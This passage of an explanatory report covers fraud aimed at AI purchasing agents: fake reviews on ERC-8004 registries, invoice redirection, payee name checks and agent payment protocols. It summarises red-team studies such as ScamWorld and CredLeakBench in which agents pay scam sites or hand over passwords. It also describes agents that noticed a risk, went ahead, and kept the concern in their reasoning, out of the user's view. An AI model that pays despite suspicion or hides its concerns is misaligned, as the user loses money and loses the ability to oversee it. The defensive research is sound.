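Suppose a fraudster opens a glove shop on a marketplace that accepts reviews only from buyers. The fraudster creates 40 false customers at $0.50 each, and each buys $20 of gloves and leaves a review. The money returns to the fraudster except for the marketplace's 10% fee, so each review costs $2.50 and all 40 cost $100. The shop then collects $4,500 in advance payments in one week, ships nothing and disappears, leaving the fraudster a profit of $4,400. The fraudster can start again the next week under another name.

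Making reviews more expensive would not remove the profit from this fraud until each of the 40 cost $112.50. A deposit that the marketplace seizes after a fraud works better. A $4,400 deposit removes the whole profit if seizure is certain, but the deposit has to be $5,500 if the marketplace manages to seize it only 80% of the time.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, derive a related threshold, at which cheating pays no better than one period of honest trade:

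deposit ÷ orders = (θ − f − r/v) ÷ (1 − a)

Here v is the value of the orders, θ the share that a cheat can keep, f the share that an honest seller earns, r the cost of restarting, and a the cost of tying up each deposited dollar. If an honest seller earns 10% and tying up capital costs 0.2% a week, the deposit in the example is (1 − 0.10 − 100/4,500) ÷ 0.998, or 0.88, of the orders' value, which is about $3,960.

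The formula leaves out future business, which gives a seller with good prospects another reason to stay honest. But as Gatta and colleagues point out, a better reputation also attracts more orders, which increases the amount the seller could steal. A deposit large enough for a new shop may therefore be far too small two years later.

Tying up the money costs an honest seller in this example only about $8 a week, but the seller has to raise nearly $4,000 before its first sale. Somebody also has to decide when a seller has cheated, and a wrong decision could ruin an honest one. Friedman and Resnick prefer plain entry fees because these require no such decision. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out poor but honest participants.

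### ERC-8004

The largest open experiment with ratings for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

It has three parts. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent's services. The reputation registry stores feedback about the agent under that number. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks, such as someone repeating an agent's calculation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working deployment of the validation registry by mid-May. Even a working one would be of limited use to a glove buyer, because nobody can check a delivery by repeating it.

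An agent's owner can also transfer its number to somebody else, and the feedback stays with the number. A fraudster could therefore buy an honest agent's track record. Transfers are public, so a customer's software could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer.

In the deployed version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operators can rate the agent, without evidence of a purchase. An earlier draft required the agent to authorise each reviewer and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Requiring authorisation would have kept out strangers, but an agent could have authorised its own fake customers and refused unhappy real ones. The draft warned that Sybil attacks remained possible.

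Xiong and colleagues collected all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To look for fake reviewers, they traced which account first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who had the same first funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
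| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as linked | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money doesn't prove fraud, because an exchange or an employer may fund the accounts of many unrelated people. The flagged shares could therefore be too high. But the largest linked groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like a program than separate customers. More than 98% of the feedback on each chain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

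The scores are also easy to change. On each chain, one top rating was enough to lift the median agent above 90 out of 100. The registry summarizes scores with a plain average and accepts almost any number as a score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Using a median would prevent this, but it would not stop a large group of false reviewers.

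Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, feedback flagged as false raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore can't correct for manipulation by subtracting a few points from every score.

The standard guards against false scores by making buyers choose whose feedback to count. This is reasonable as a design, but buyers then have to know which reviewers to trust, and the independent services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist. The sums at risk appear small so far. The median agent on Base with traceable income had received $0.70, and the study did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of a false score.

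### Ratings from verified purchases

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or a completed task. This would remove most of the existing feedback, but it would not stop a seller from buying from itself. A seller that does this on a marketplace with a 10% fee loses 10% of each purchase, but on an open payment network it loses only a tiny transaction fee.

The rule also excludes honest ratings from customers who paid by another method. On a public blockchain, it reveals who bought from whom, which a dental practice may not want its competitors to see.

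The purchase behind a rating also shows what was rated. A seller could earn hundreds of good ratings on $5 boxes of gloves and then take payment for a $5,000 steriliser it doesn't have. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate scores for different kinds of work, because a single score lets a party exploit a reputation it earned elsewhere. Newcomers then have to build a record for each kind of work.

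### Ratings through suppliers one already knows

A buyer can give more weight to people it has some connection with, as it does with an edge name from its accountant. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with payment records and no written reviews. The method looks for a route from the buyer to a supplier the buyer already pays, then to another customer of that supplier, and then to the new seller.

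Suppose the practice has paid Northfield $2,000. A clinic in the next town has paid Northfield $500 and a mask seller $800. In the simplest version of the method, this route can add at most $500 to the mask seller's score, the smallest of the three amounts. If a fraudster creates a fake clinic that spends $1 at Northfield and a million dollars at the fraudster's own mask shop, the route adds at most $1 to the shop's score. The score can't exceed the total the practice has paid its own suppliers, however many routes there are. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a similar limit, so adding identities to an attacker's part of the network can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to that part.

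Ramji and colleagues tested their method on 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay within a web request. The median payment was one cent. The most accurate version ranked the buyer's next new supplier first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of customers. To manipulate it, an attacker had to spend about 20% of the targeted buyer's total spending, compared with 0.9% for a common method that counts customers with overlapping purchases.

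These results show that the method predicts where buyers go next, but they don't show that those suppliers are honest. The protection is also weak for small buyers, since 20% of $50 is only $10. Ramji and colleagues count the money an attacker spends at honest suppliers as lost, which is fair for one-cent data requests. But a fake clinic that buys $500 of gloves from Northfield can resell them and recover much of the cost.

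The method reduces buyers' privacy, because somebody must be able to see all the payments. A marketplace could use its own records without publishing them. The method also can't help a practice with no suppliers yet, or rate a new seller that no customer of the practice's suppliers has paid.

### One identity per person

Proof of personhood limits each human being to one identity in a system. Friedman and Resnick describe a version that protects privacy. An intermediary checks a person's identity and signs a new public key for them without seeing it, much as one can sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has received their one key, but not which key it is. Others have suggested handing out one anonymous token per person at public events.

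Both versions take time and organisation, and exclude people who can't attend or lack documents. They also suit reviewers better than sellers, because a seller may be a company rather than a person, and one person may run several honest agents.

People can also rent out their identities. If 40 people each agreed to review the false glove shop for $20, the reviews would cost $800 plus the marketplace's fees. The fraudster would still keep more than $3,600 of the $4,500, but would have to find 40 new people to repeat the fraud.

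## Checking where the money goes

A seller's good ratings don't protect a buyer whose payment goes to somebody else. The practice may find the right Northfield, on the right domain, and still send its money to a thief's account. The payment destination has its own identifier, which may be a bank account number, a merchant account for card payments, or a blockchain wallet address. A buyer can't work out this identifier from the seller's name or domain, so a thief can divert the money by changing only the payment details.

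### Invoice fraud

In an invoice scam, a criminal persuades someone who means to pay a real supplier to send the money to a different account. The criminal has often intercepted emails or broken into an email account, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body.

Suppose a thief gets into Northfield's email account, waits until Northfield has shipped $3,000 of gloves, and sends the practice the real invoice with only the account number changed. The email comes from Northfield's own domain, the order number is right, and the gloves have arrived.

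UK Finance's members recorded 2,305 such cases in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. Business accounts lost £28 million of this, or about £23,000 per case. They got back 38% of their losses, compared with 71% for personal accounts. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a fraudulent one harder to spot.

American figures are much larger but cover a wider category, business email compromise, which also includes fake orders from a company's boss. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 24,768 complaints in this category in 2025. An IC3 brochure reports losses of $3 billion, or roughly $120,000 per complaint. Most of the money went by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

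An agent that pays whatever account an invoice lists is easy to defraud. Northfield's record in the address book therefore needs a field for payment details that only the office manager may set. Ordinary code can then compare the account number on each invoice with the stored one. If they differ, the software holds the payment until the office manager has called Northfield on the number in the record. This works even if a thief controls Northfield's mailbox, but it can't help with the first payment to a supplier.

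### How a payee name check works

Banks traditionally delivered transfers by account number and ignored the name the payer had typed. Britain's largest banks began comparing the two in 2020, under a scheme called Confirmation of Payee, and most other British banks have since joined. A check has four steps:

1. The payer enters the payee's name, sort code and account number, and says whether the account is personal or business.
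2. The payer's bank sends these details to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with the account holder's name in its own records and sends back a result.
4. The payer's bank shows the result, and the payer decides whether to go ahead.

The EU's version, Verification of Payee, works much the same way. The payer's bank sends the account number (IBAN) and the name, and the payee's bank compares them, according to SEPAmail's *IPR (Instant Payment Regulation)*. If the payee is a company, the banks may be able to check another unique identifier instead of the name, such as the LEI on which the vLEI is based. The check covers ordinary transfers as well as instant ones, as Siebrecht notes. Banks in the euro area have had to offer it since 9 October 2025, and banks in other EU countries have until July 2027.

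| Result | What it means | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name agrees with the bank's records | Nothing further |
| Close match | The names differ slightly | The account holder's actual name |
| No match | The names differ | A warning that the money may go to somebody else |
| Not possible | The bank could not complete the check | That nobody has checked the name |

Banks use different criteria to decide between these results. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) gives punctuation, word order and company endings such as "GmbH" as examples of minor differences that lead to a close match. But no common rule covers typing errors or variations in company names, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee*, so companies that trade under several names risk false mismatches.

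A close match needs particular care. If the practice enters "Northfield Supplies" with the account number of the hardware shop, Northfield Supply, the bank could easily treat the difference as a typing error and return the shop's real name. The agent's software should then compare that name exactly with the wholesaler's legal name in the address book, because a language model might accept the two as a match.

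The agent's payment software should also stop the payment if the result is "no match" or "not possible". Both schemes leave the decision to the payer, on the assumption that a person will read and consider the warning. An agent using the bank's website may click past the warning without considering it.

### What a match does not prove

The check compares the account holder's name with the name the payer enters. If the agent copies that name from a fraudulent invoice, the thief controls both names. The invoice might include the line "Please pay our finance partner, NS Receivables Ltd", and if the thief has opened an account in that company's name, the names will match. They will also match for a private individual's account if the agent is willing to pay a private individual. The agent should therefore take the name from the address book, or from the paid invoice or company register that the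 office manager used to set up the record.

Even then, an account belonging to a second company registered as Northfield Supplies would match, unless the bank checked an LEI or similar identifier.

A name check also can't detect a seller that takes the money and ships nothing. UK Finance separates "malicious redirection", in which the money goes to someone other than the intended payee, from "malicious payee" fraud, in which the intended payee is the fraudster. It suggests that Confirmation of Payee helps with redirection, but people who trust a payee tend to ignore warnings.

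The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation lets businesses that submit payments in batches opt out of the check. A practice whose agent pays all its suppliers in one file every Friday should make sure it has not opted out. Neither scheme covers a transfer between two American banks.

### Have the checks reduced fraud?

British figures are consistent with the name check having a real effect. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from invoice and mandate fraud fell by 40%, from £68.8 million to £41.3 million, and the number of cases fell by about half. All forms of redirection went from more than half to just under a quarter of losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the account holder into making the payment. But banks also introduced better detection and more warnings in those years, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the name check alone.

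Meanwhile, losses to malicious payees rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Some criminals may have switched to frauds that a name check can't catch. Total losses are still growing. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised push payment losses rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million.

Evidence from the euro area is thinner because the check is new. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) notes that the check was introduced too late in 2025 to show in that year's Cypriot figures. In Italy, the fraud rate for instant transfers was 38% lower in the second half of 2025 than in the first half, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Payments*, an account of a Bank of Italy report. The Bank of Italy credits several measures that banks took under the new regulation, including the name check. However, the rate was 53% lower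 than a year earlier, which implies that it fell by about 24% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, before the check became compulsory. The check was in force for less than three months of the second half of 2025, when the rate fell further.

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, runs a service that checks whether a name matches an account number. It handled 57.4 million checks in its first five months. The bank's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* cites a survey in which 68% of people had noticed a name check, and half of those said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Most of these transfers were probably mistakes rather than fraud, since the question covered any mismatch.

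False alarms are a bigger problem. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that 60% of checks in Luxembourg gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the other 7% were not possible. The French figures look similar. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports full or partial matches for 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month.

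Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 4 in every 100,000 Italian bank transfers are fraudulent. In Luxembourg, 100,000 checks would produce 14,000 "no match" results. If the fraud rate there is similar, at most 4 of those results, or one in 3,500, would involve fraud. People who see that many false alarms will learn to ignore them. An agent can avoid most of them by storing each supplier's exact legal name after the first successful check, so that a later "no match" is unusual enough to justify a phone call.

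The European scheme is still expanding. The European Payments Council, which runs it, reports that 2,768 payment providers had joined by April 2026 (EPC, 2026). The next major version is due to take effect in November 2027. Proposals for it include extending the scheme to payments in other currencies and to countries outside the European Economic Area that already take part in Europe's shared system for euro payments.

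### Paying by card

When an agent pays by card, the money goes to a merchant account. A bank or payment company, called the acquirer, opens this account for the shop and must vet it under the card network's rules. The acquirer has good reason to vet the shop carefully, because it usually has to cover refunds if the shop disappears.

Vetting shows that an acquirer accepted the business, but not that it is the business the office manager meant. The hardware shop could pass honestly, and a fraudster could pass with a newly registered company. Before paying, the buyer's agent usually can't see which merchant account a checkout page uses, so it has nothing to compare with the address book.

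Card payments compensate for this by letting buyers dispute a charge. If gloves never arrive, the practice can ask its own bank to reclaim the money from the acquirer, usually within about four months. The practice may still lose a dispute, especially if a fraudster sends something worthless and produces proof of delivery.

A fake shop may also steal the card number. Fraudulent remote purchases with British cards came to £423.5 million in 2025, across 3.2 million cases averaging £132. Banks refund nearly all victims of card fraud, according to UK Finance. A one-time card with a low limit makes a stolen number almost worthless.

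UK Finance also describes a fraud in which the goods do arrive. A fake shop on social media takes a customer's payment, buys the product from a genuine retailer with somebody else's stolen card, and has it delivered to the customer. The practice might receive real gloves from the real Northfield while its money went to a thief. An agent that adds sellers to its address book after every successful delivery would save the thief's shop as a good supplier.

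### Signed instructions

An ordinary card payment shows that somebody had the card details, but not what the buyer told an agent to do. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill this gap. GLEIF lists AP2's aims as proving that the agent had authority, letting the merchant verify what the user wanted, and settling who is responsible for fraud or error. AP2 supplies signed documents, called mandates, to go with a payment, while the money itself moves by card or another method.

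In Google's first published version, the mandates depend on whether the buyer is present. If the office manager is there to approve the purchase, Northfield signs a cart that lists the items, the price and the seller. The office manager then uses a key on their own device to sign an approval of the cart and the payment. The signatures fix the payee, because neither Northfield nor a thief can change the cart afterwards without invalidating them.

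If the office manager won't be present, he or she signs an instruction in advance, such as "nitrile gloves, up to $400, by Friday", and the agent later finds a seller that fits. In this version, the buyer may list the permitted sellers but doesn't have to. Without a list, the agent may use any suitable seller, so an impostor that offers gloves for $390 would satisfy the mandate. If there is a list, it contains plain names, so somebody still has to determine which "Northfield Supplies" the mandate means.

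A separate payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which it published in March 2026, links three signatures:

1. The card issuer, or another provider of credentials, signs a statement that ties the user's public key to the card.
2. The user signs the purchase or, when delegating, a set of limits together with the agent's public key. The limits can include an amount and a list of permitted payees.
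3. A delegated agent signs the actual purchase, including the payee and the amount.

The card network can check the agent's purchase against the user's limits and refuse payment to anyone who isn't on the user's list of approved payees. If the user leaves the choice of payee open, the signatures prove only that the agent chose this payee. Verifiable Intent protects Northfield from an impostor only if the list identifies the practice by something more exact than its name.

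Both systems would make invoice fraud harder. A thief who got into Northfield's mailbox could edit an invoice but couldn't sign a new cart without Northfield's key. The thief could probably sign one too if they controlled Northfield's shop software.

Both are also new. GLEIF reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay, the service that uses Verifiable Intent, has processed agents' purchases in production since December 2025. Most small suppliers still send invoices by email, and an agent can't demand a signed cart from a wholesaler that has no way to produce one.

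### Paying an address

Under x402, an agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. When the agent requests a web page or data, the server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, token, blockchain and wallet address for the payment.

In the usual method, the agent's wallet signs an authorisation that contains its own address, the payee's address, the amount, the validity period and a random number that prevents reuse. The server, or a company working for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The server then delivers what the agent asked for.

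The payment is tied to the payee's address more tightly than in an ordinary bank transfer, because changing one character of the address invalidates the signature. But the address comes from the server that requests the payment, and no bank checks it against a name. If the agent has reached a fake Northfield, it will sign a valid payment to the fake Northfield's wallet. The agent could compare the address with one in the practice's records, but only if Northfield had supplied it earlier through a reliable channel.

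Once the blockchain has confirmed the transfer, the payer can't reverse it. An honest seller can send the money back, but x402 has no equivalent of a card dispute. This would matter a great deal for a $3,000 invoice, but it hardly matters for most purchases agents make this way, since the median x402 payment in the study by Ramji and colleagues was one cent.

Card companies are moving into stablecoins too. GLEIF cites reports from June that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe were building a joint stablecoin platform, and Visa was testing settlement on nine blockchains. Settling payments in stablecoins doesn't by itself give buyers the right to dispute them.

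| Method | What identifies the payee | Is the payee bound into the payer's instruction? | Can the payer reverse the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Account number | Yes, by number, with a separate name check in some countries | Not by right, though some victims of fraud get refunds |
| Card | Merchant account | Not by any signature of the buyer's | Yes, through a dispute |
| AP2 or Verifiable Intent | The seller named in the cart or purchase | Yes in the final purchase, but advance instructions may leave it open | Depends on the payment method underneath |
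| x402 | Wallet address | Yes | No |

### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse individuals, charities and microbusinesses that fraudsters trick into making a transfer. The standard maximum is £85,000, and the victim must claim within 13 months. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. According to UK Finance, banks reimbursed 88% of covered losses in the first year.

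Many business payments fall outside the rules. A microbusiness has fewer than ten staff, so a larger dental practice would not qualify. The consumer group Which? points out that the rules also exclude international transfers and transfers within the same bank. According to UK Finance, fraud losses on international transfers rose 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million, and the number of fraudulent payments within the same bank more than tripled. These gaps help explain why victims of invoice fraud got back only 48% of their money that year.

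EU law protects the payer less. A bank that sends the money to the account number it received has generally met its obligation, even if the number belongs to a thief. Under an exception in the Instant Payments Regulation, the bank should refund the payer without delay if it fails to carry out the name check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result. A payer who ignores a warning may lose the right to a refund, and banks should explain this to their customers. Across the European Economic Area, users bore 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud, according to Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

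Instant transfers are harder to recover because they must reach the payee's account within ten seconds. But the regulation lets customers set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse anything above it. A practice could use this to cap an agent's spending by instant transfer. Because the limit is set at the bank, no text on a web page can change it.

The EU is revising its payments law, and the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) is the agreed text from May. The European Commission's original 2023 draft would have made banks refund consumers deceived by someone posing as their bank. That rule would not help a dental practice tricked by a fake glove supplier.

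Card payers are better protected than x402 buyers, who bear the loss unless somebody returns the money voluntarily. If an impostor takes the practice's card payment and sends nothing, a successful dispute passes the loss to the impostor's acquirer. If a thief uses the card, the cardholder usually owes little or nothing. US federal law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, and EU law generally caps liability for unauthorised payments at €50.

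Fraud rules also don't cover honest mistakes. If the agent mistakenly pays the hardware shop for gloves by bank transfer, nobody has committed fraud, so the practice has to ask for its money back.

These rules assume that a person either approved a payment or didn't. UK Finance, for example, defines authorised push payment fraud as tricking "a person" into authorising a payment. When a fake page tricks an agent, the office manager may never have seen the page or the payment. The practice could argue that it had authorised a payment only to Northfield, while the bank could answer that the practice had authorised the agent. No court or regulator appears to have settled which argument is right, or whether a business is grossly negligent if it lets an agent pay new suppliers unsupervised or if its agent clicks past a "no match" warning.

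GLEIF thinks existing law can allocate liability as long as the parties can prove what authority the agent had. Signed mandates would supply that proof, though it may not help the buyer. A payment to an impostor plainly exceeds the office manager's mandate if the mandate names Northfield's domain. But if it specifies only "gloves, up to $400", the bank can point out that the agent did what the practice had authorised.

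## How agents behave on fraudulent sites

Arguments over who pays for an agent's mistake matter only if agents pay fraudsters. Since 2025, security companies and researchers have sent agents to fake shops, banks and investment sites to find out how often they pay.

### The first demonstrations

In 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent. *Scamlexity* describes how Guardio's researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, then told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet found the watch, filled in the user's saved address and card number, and placed the order without asking. In others it refused, or asked the user to complete the checkout.

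The second test began with an email from a new ProtonMail address, supposedly from an investment manager at Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then asked the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form. The user could still have refused, but they had not seen the sender's address, and the request now came from their own assistant.

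Guardio tested one product, has a commercial interest in alarming results, and doesn't report how many runs had each outcome. The tests therefore show that an agent could pay a fake shop, but not how likely it was to do so.

### Rebuilding real scams

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a much larger scale. Real scam sites soon disappear, and an agent tested on a live one could send money to criminals. The researchers therefore collected 88,009 reported addresses, recovered 9,152 complete pages from the web and its archives, and chose 363 sites to rebuild on their own machines. These sites cover 26 languages and include shops, rentals, job offers, loans and investment schemes. The researchers built 53 legitimate sites in the same way for comparison.

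Many frauds show nothing wrong until the victim has paid, as when a shop takes an order and never ships it. To make the test fair, every rebuilt site displays some sign of the fraud before the agent can take the final step, such as confirming a payment. About half of the original pages already contained at least part of such a sign, and the researchers added one to the rest. One rental site, for example, asks the renter to send a $150 deposit to a private person's account and says the deposit won't count towards the rent.

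Six models used the same simple browser, which gave them a screenshot, the web address, and a list of the page's text and controls. Each agent started on the scam site with an ordinary request, such as booking the rental, and had one attempt of up to 60 actions. Each model did 377 tasks, for a total of 2,262 runs.

A run counted as deceived if the site's log showed that the agent had taken the final step, whatever the agent said about it. It counted as detected if the agent didn't take that step and warned the user, and as failed otherwise. A language model checked the agents' final messages for warnings, and it agreed closely with people who labelled 111 of the messages. Its mistakes couldn't affect the deception rates, which came from the log.

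### Payments and passwords

The scams deceived the agents in 22% of runs overall. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment, in which the researchers asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked | False alarms when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
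| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's low rate makes it look slightly better than it is. In 10% of its runs on scam sites, it neither paid nor gave a warning, mostly because of its limitations as an agent.

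Agents' behavior depended more on what the scam asked for than on which model they used. Agents complied with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This may be because developers have trained models to guard passwords, while a payment is often what the user asked for.

Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. The hardest fifth of sites accounted for 67% of the deceived runs. Wu and colleagues describe these as sites that look like ordinary shops or services and ask for an ordinary payment. On sites selling goods that would never arrive, which would include a fake glove wholesaler, the deception rate ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 49% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

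### Noticing a risk and paying anyway

The agent was deceived in 492 runs, and in 220 of these (45%) it had named a specific risk before it went ahead. When one site demanded 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, the agent described the terms correctly and still paid.

Across the payment and credential tasks, agents that raised a concern went ahead in 331 of 1,793 runs (18%), and nearly all of those 331 were payments. The 45% figure leaves out all the agents that became suspicious and stopped, so it can't show how much difference suspicion makes.

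Agents that raised a concern but were still deceived usually cited the user's request as their reason to continue (317 of 354 runs, by a somewhat broader count). Some treated a spending limit as consent to any unexpected fee that fitted within it. Agents that stopped often argued that the user had never agreed to the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. If the office manager allows up to $400 for gloves and a site adds a $30 "release fee", for example, it is unclear from the instruction whether the agent may pay it. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, and setting an explicit budget had no clear effect on whether agents with concerns went ahead.

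The office manager might not learn of the concern either. In 164 of the 220 runs, it appeared in the model's reasoning but not in any of its messages, so anyone monitoring only the messages would have missed it.

When the researchers asked agents directly whether the site was a scam, instead of giving them the task, the agents recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. The question suggests fraud, so this doesn't prove that they had recognised the same scams while shopping. On a sample of 80 sites, the agents usually pointed to fake reviews, seals and similar decorations, but explained how the fraud worked in only 33% to 51% of cases.

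Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found a similar gap with four older models. They gave agents a user's personal details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent them to 91 fake sites. Without any advice about privacy, the agents gave the attacker critical details at rates ranging from 54.5% of sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

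The researchers then told the agents to stop before every submission and consider whether the site was safe. Agents that called the site suspicious still handed over critical details in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% when they voiced no suspicion. Suspicion went with far fewer leaks, but not few enough to make it a good safeguard. Roy and colleagues conclude that something outside the model's reasoning has to intercept the submission.

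They also report no leaks on ten harmless sites that asked for the same details. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because they count a leak only when data reaches an attacker, and a harmless site has no attacker.

### What a warning changes

The simplest defence ScamWorld tested was one extra sentence in the request, which warned the agent about scam sites and told it to check before paying or giving out information. With this warning, the deception rate for Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash fell from about 25% to about 1% overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. The three models completed 154 of 159 tasks on legitimate sites, a rate 3 percentage points lower than without the warning, and four of the five failures were Qwen's.

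The size of the effect suggests that the models could already recognise these scams but weren't checking for them. Telling them that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect, as it turned 77 runs from deceived to detected and 61 from detected to deceived.

A warning's drawback is less certain than its benefit, because 53 legitimate sites are too few to measure it well. The drawback was much larger in CredLeakBench, the test of fake login pages. Ahmed and colleagues compared neutral requests with ones that asked the agent to confirm the site was genuine before logging in. The cautious wording cut Claude Sonnet 5's leak rate from 32.8% to 7.8%, but raised the share of genuine sites it failed to log in to from 1.0% to 51.6%. In half of these tests, though, the agent had no official domain to check against, so it was right to stop.

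Longer advice can work too. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes how 1Password, a password-manager company, tested eight models on 30 workplace scenarios. Their safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest, opened a link to acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud, submitted the user's real password, and only then pointed out that the address was a lookalike. With 1,200 words of general security guidance, all eight models scored between 95% and 99%. The guidance included a rule to read a link's domain from right to left before opening it.

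1Password wrote both the scenarios and the guidance, and Meller gives no figure for how often the guided models refused harmless requests. Other models may also improve less with guidance. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, escalating advice reduced the leak rate from 93.1% to 60.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 82.3% to 77.4% for Llama 4 Scout.

### Judging the page or the party

ScamWorld's agents seem to have paid little attention to whose site they were on. When the researchers hid the web address, deception rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Only 3.2% of the warnings cited the address alone, and nearly all the others cited the page's content, sometimes along with the address. The researchers also gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash access to a search engine and several services for checking websites, but neither model used any of them in 100 runs.

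The agents appear to have judged a site mainly by what it offered, but they gave some weight to who was offering it. They were less likely to continue after noticing a suspicious domain than after noticing an extra fee or a private payee, and a site with a plausible domain under its own brand had 2.4 times the odds of deceiving them. Hiding the address left the other signs of fraud on the page, so an agent could still reach the same verdict from those. The experiment shows that agents seldom needed the address on these sites, but not what they would do if the address were the only clue.

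CredLeakBench comes closer to testing that, because most of its fake login pages differ from the real ones only in their address or connection. GPT-5.6 Luna gave away account details on about half of them when the user asked it to log in. In ScamWorld, the same model fell for 6% of the credential-phishing scams. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and software differed, but the large gap suggests that the model is much better at spotting a suspicious offer than a wrong address. The MalURLBench results for older models suggest the same.

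This is a problem for a buyer whose supplier's website has been cloned. A copy of Northfield's site with normal prices and terms but a different bank account contains no suspicious offer.

Checking identity would have exposed only some of ScamWorld's frauds. Of the 363 sites, 157 impersonated another brand or merchant, and an agent could have compared their domains with the real company's. Many of the others used their own names, although an agent might have noticed that the user had never dealt with them.

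### Which tricks persuade an agent

Fraudsters pressure people with deadlines, rewards and official-looking notices. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested such tricks on five open-source agent programs, all running GPT-4o, an old model. They added pop-ups and extra form fields to pages for shopping, travel, surveys and other everyday tasks. These asked for personal data or permissions, or offered a malicious download. On average, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time.

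The most effective trick, with a 76.0% success rate, was an extra step that looked like part of the task. In one experiment, agents registering for course A saw an instruction on the form to continue with additional steps. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time when the instruction mentioned course A, compared with 48.4% when it mentioned course B. A fake glove shop could use the same trick by asking the practice to "verify your account to complete this order".

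Messages forged to look like they came from trusted parties succeeded almost as often, 75.8% of the time. Removing words such as "official", "government" and "bank" lowered their success rate by 14.3%. Any forger can use such words, so they are not reliable evidence that a message is genuine.

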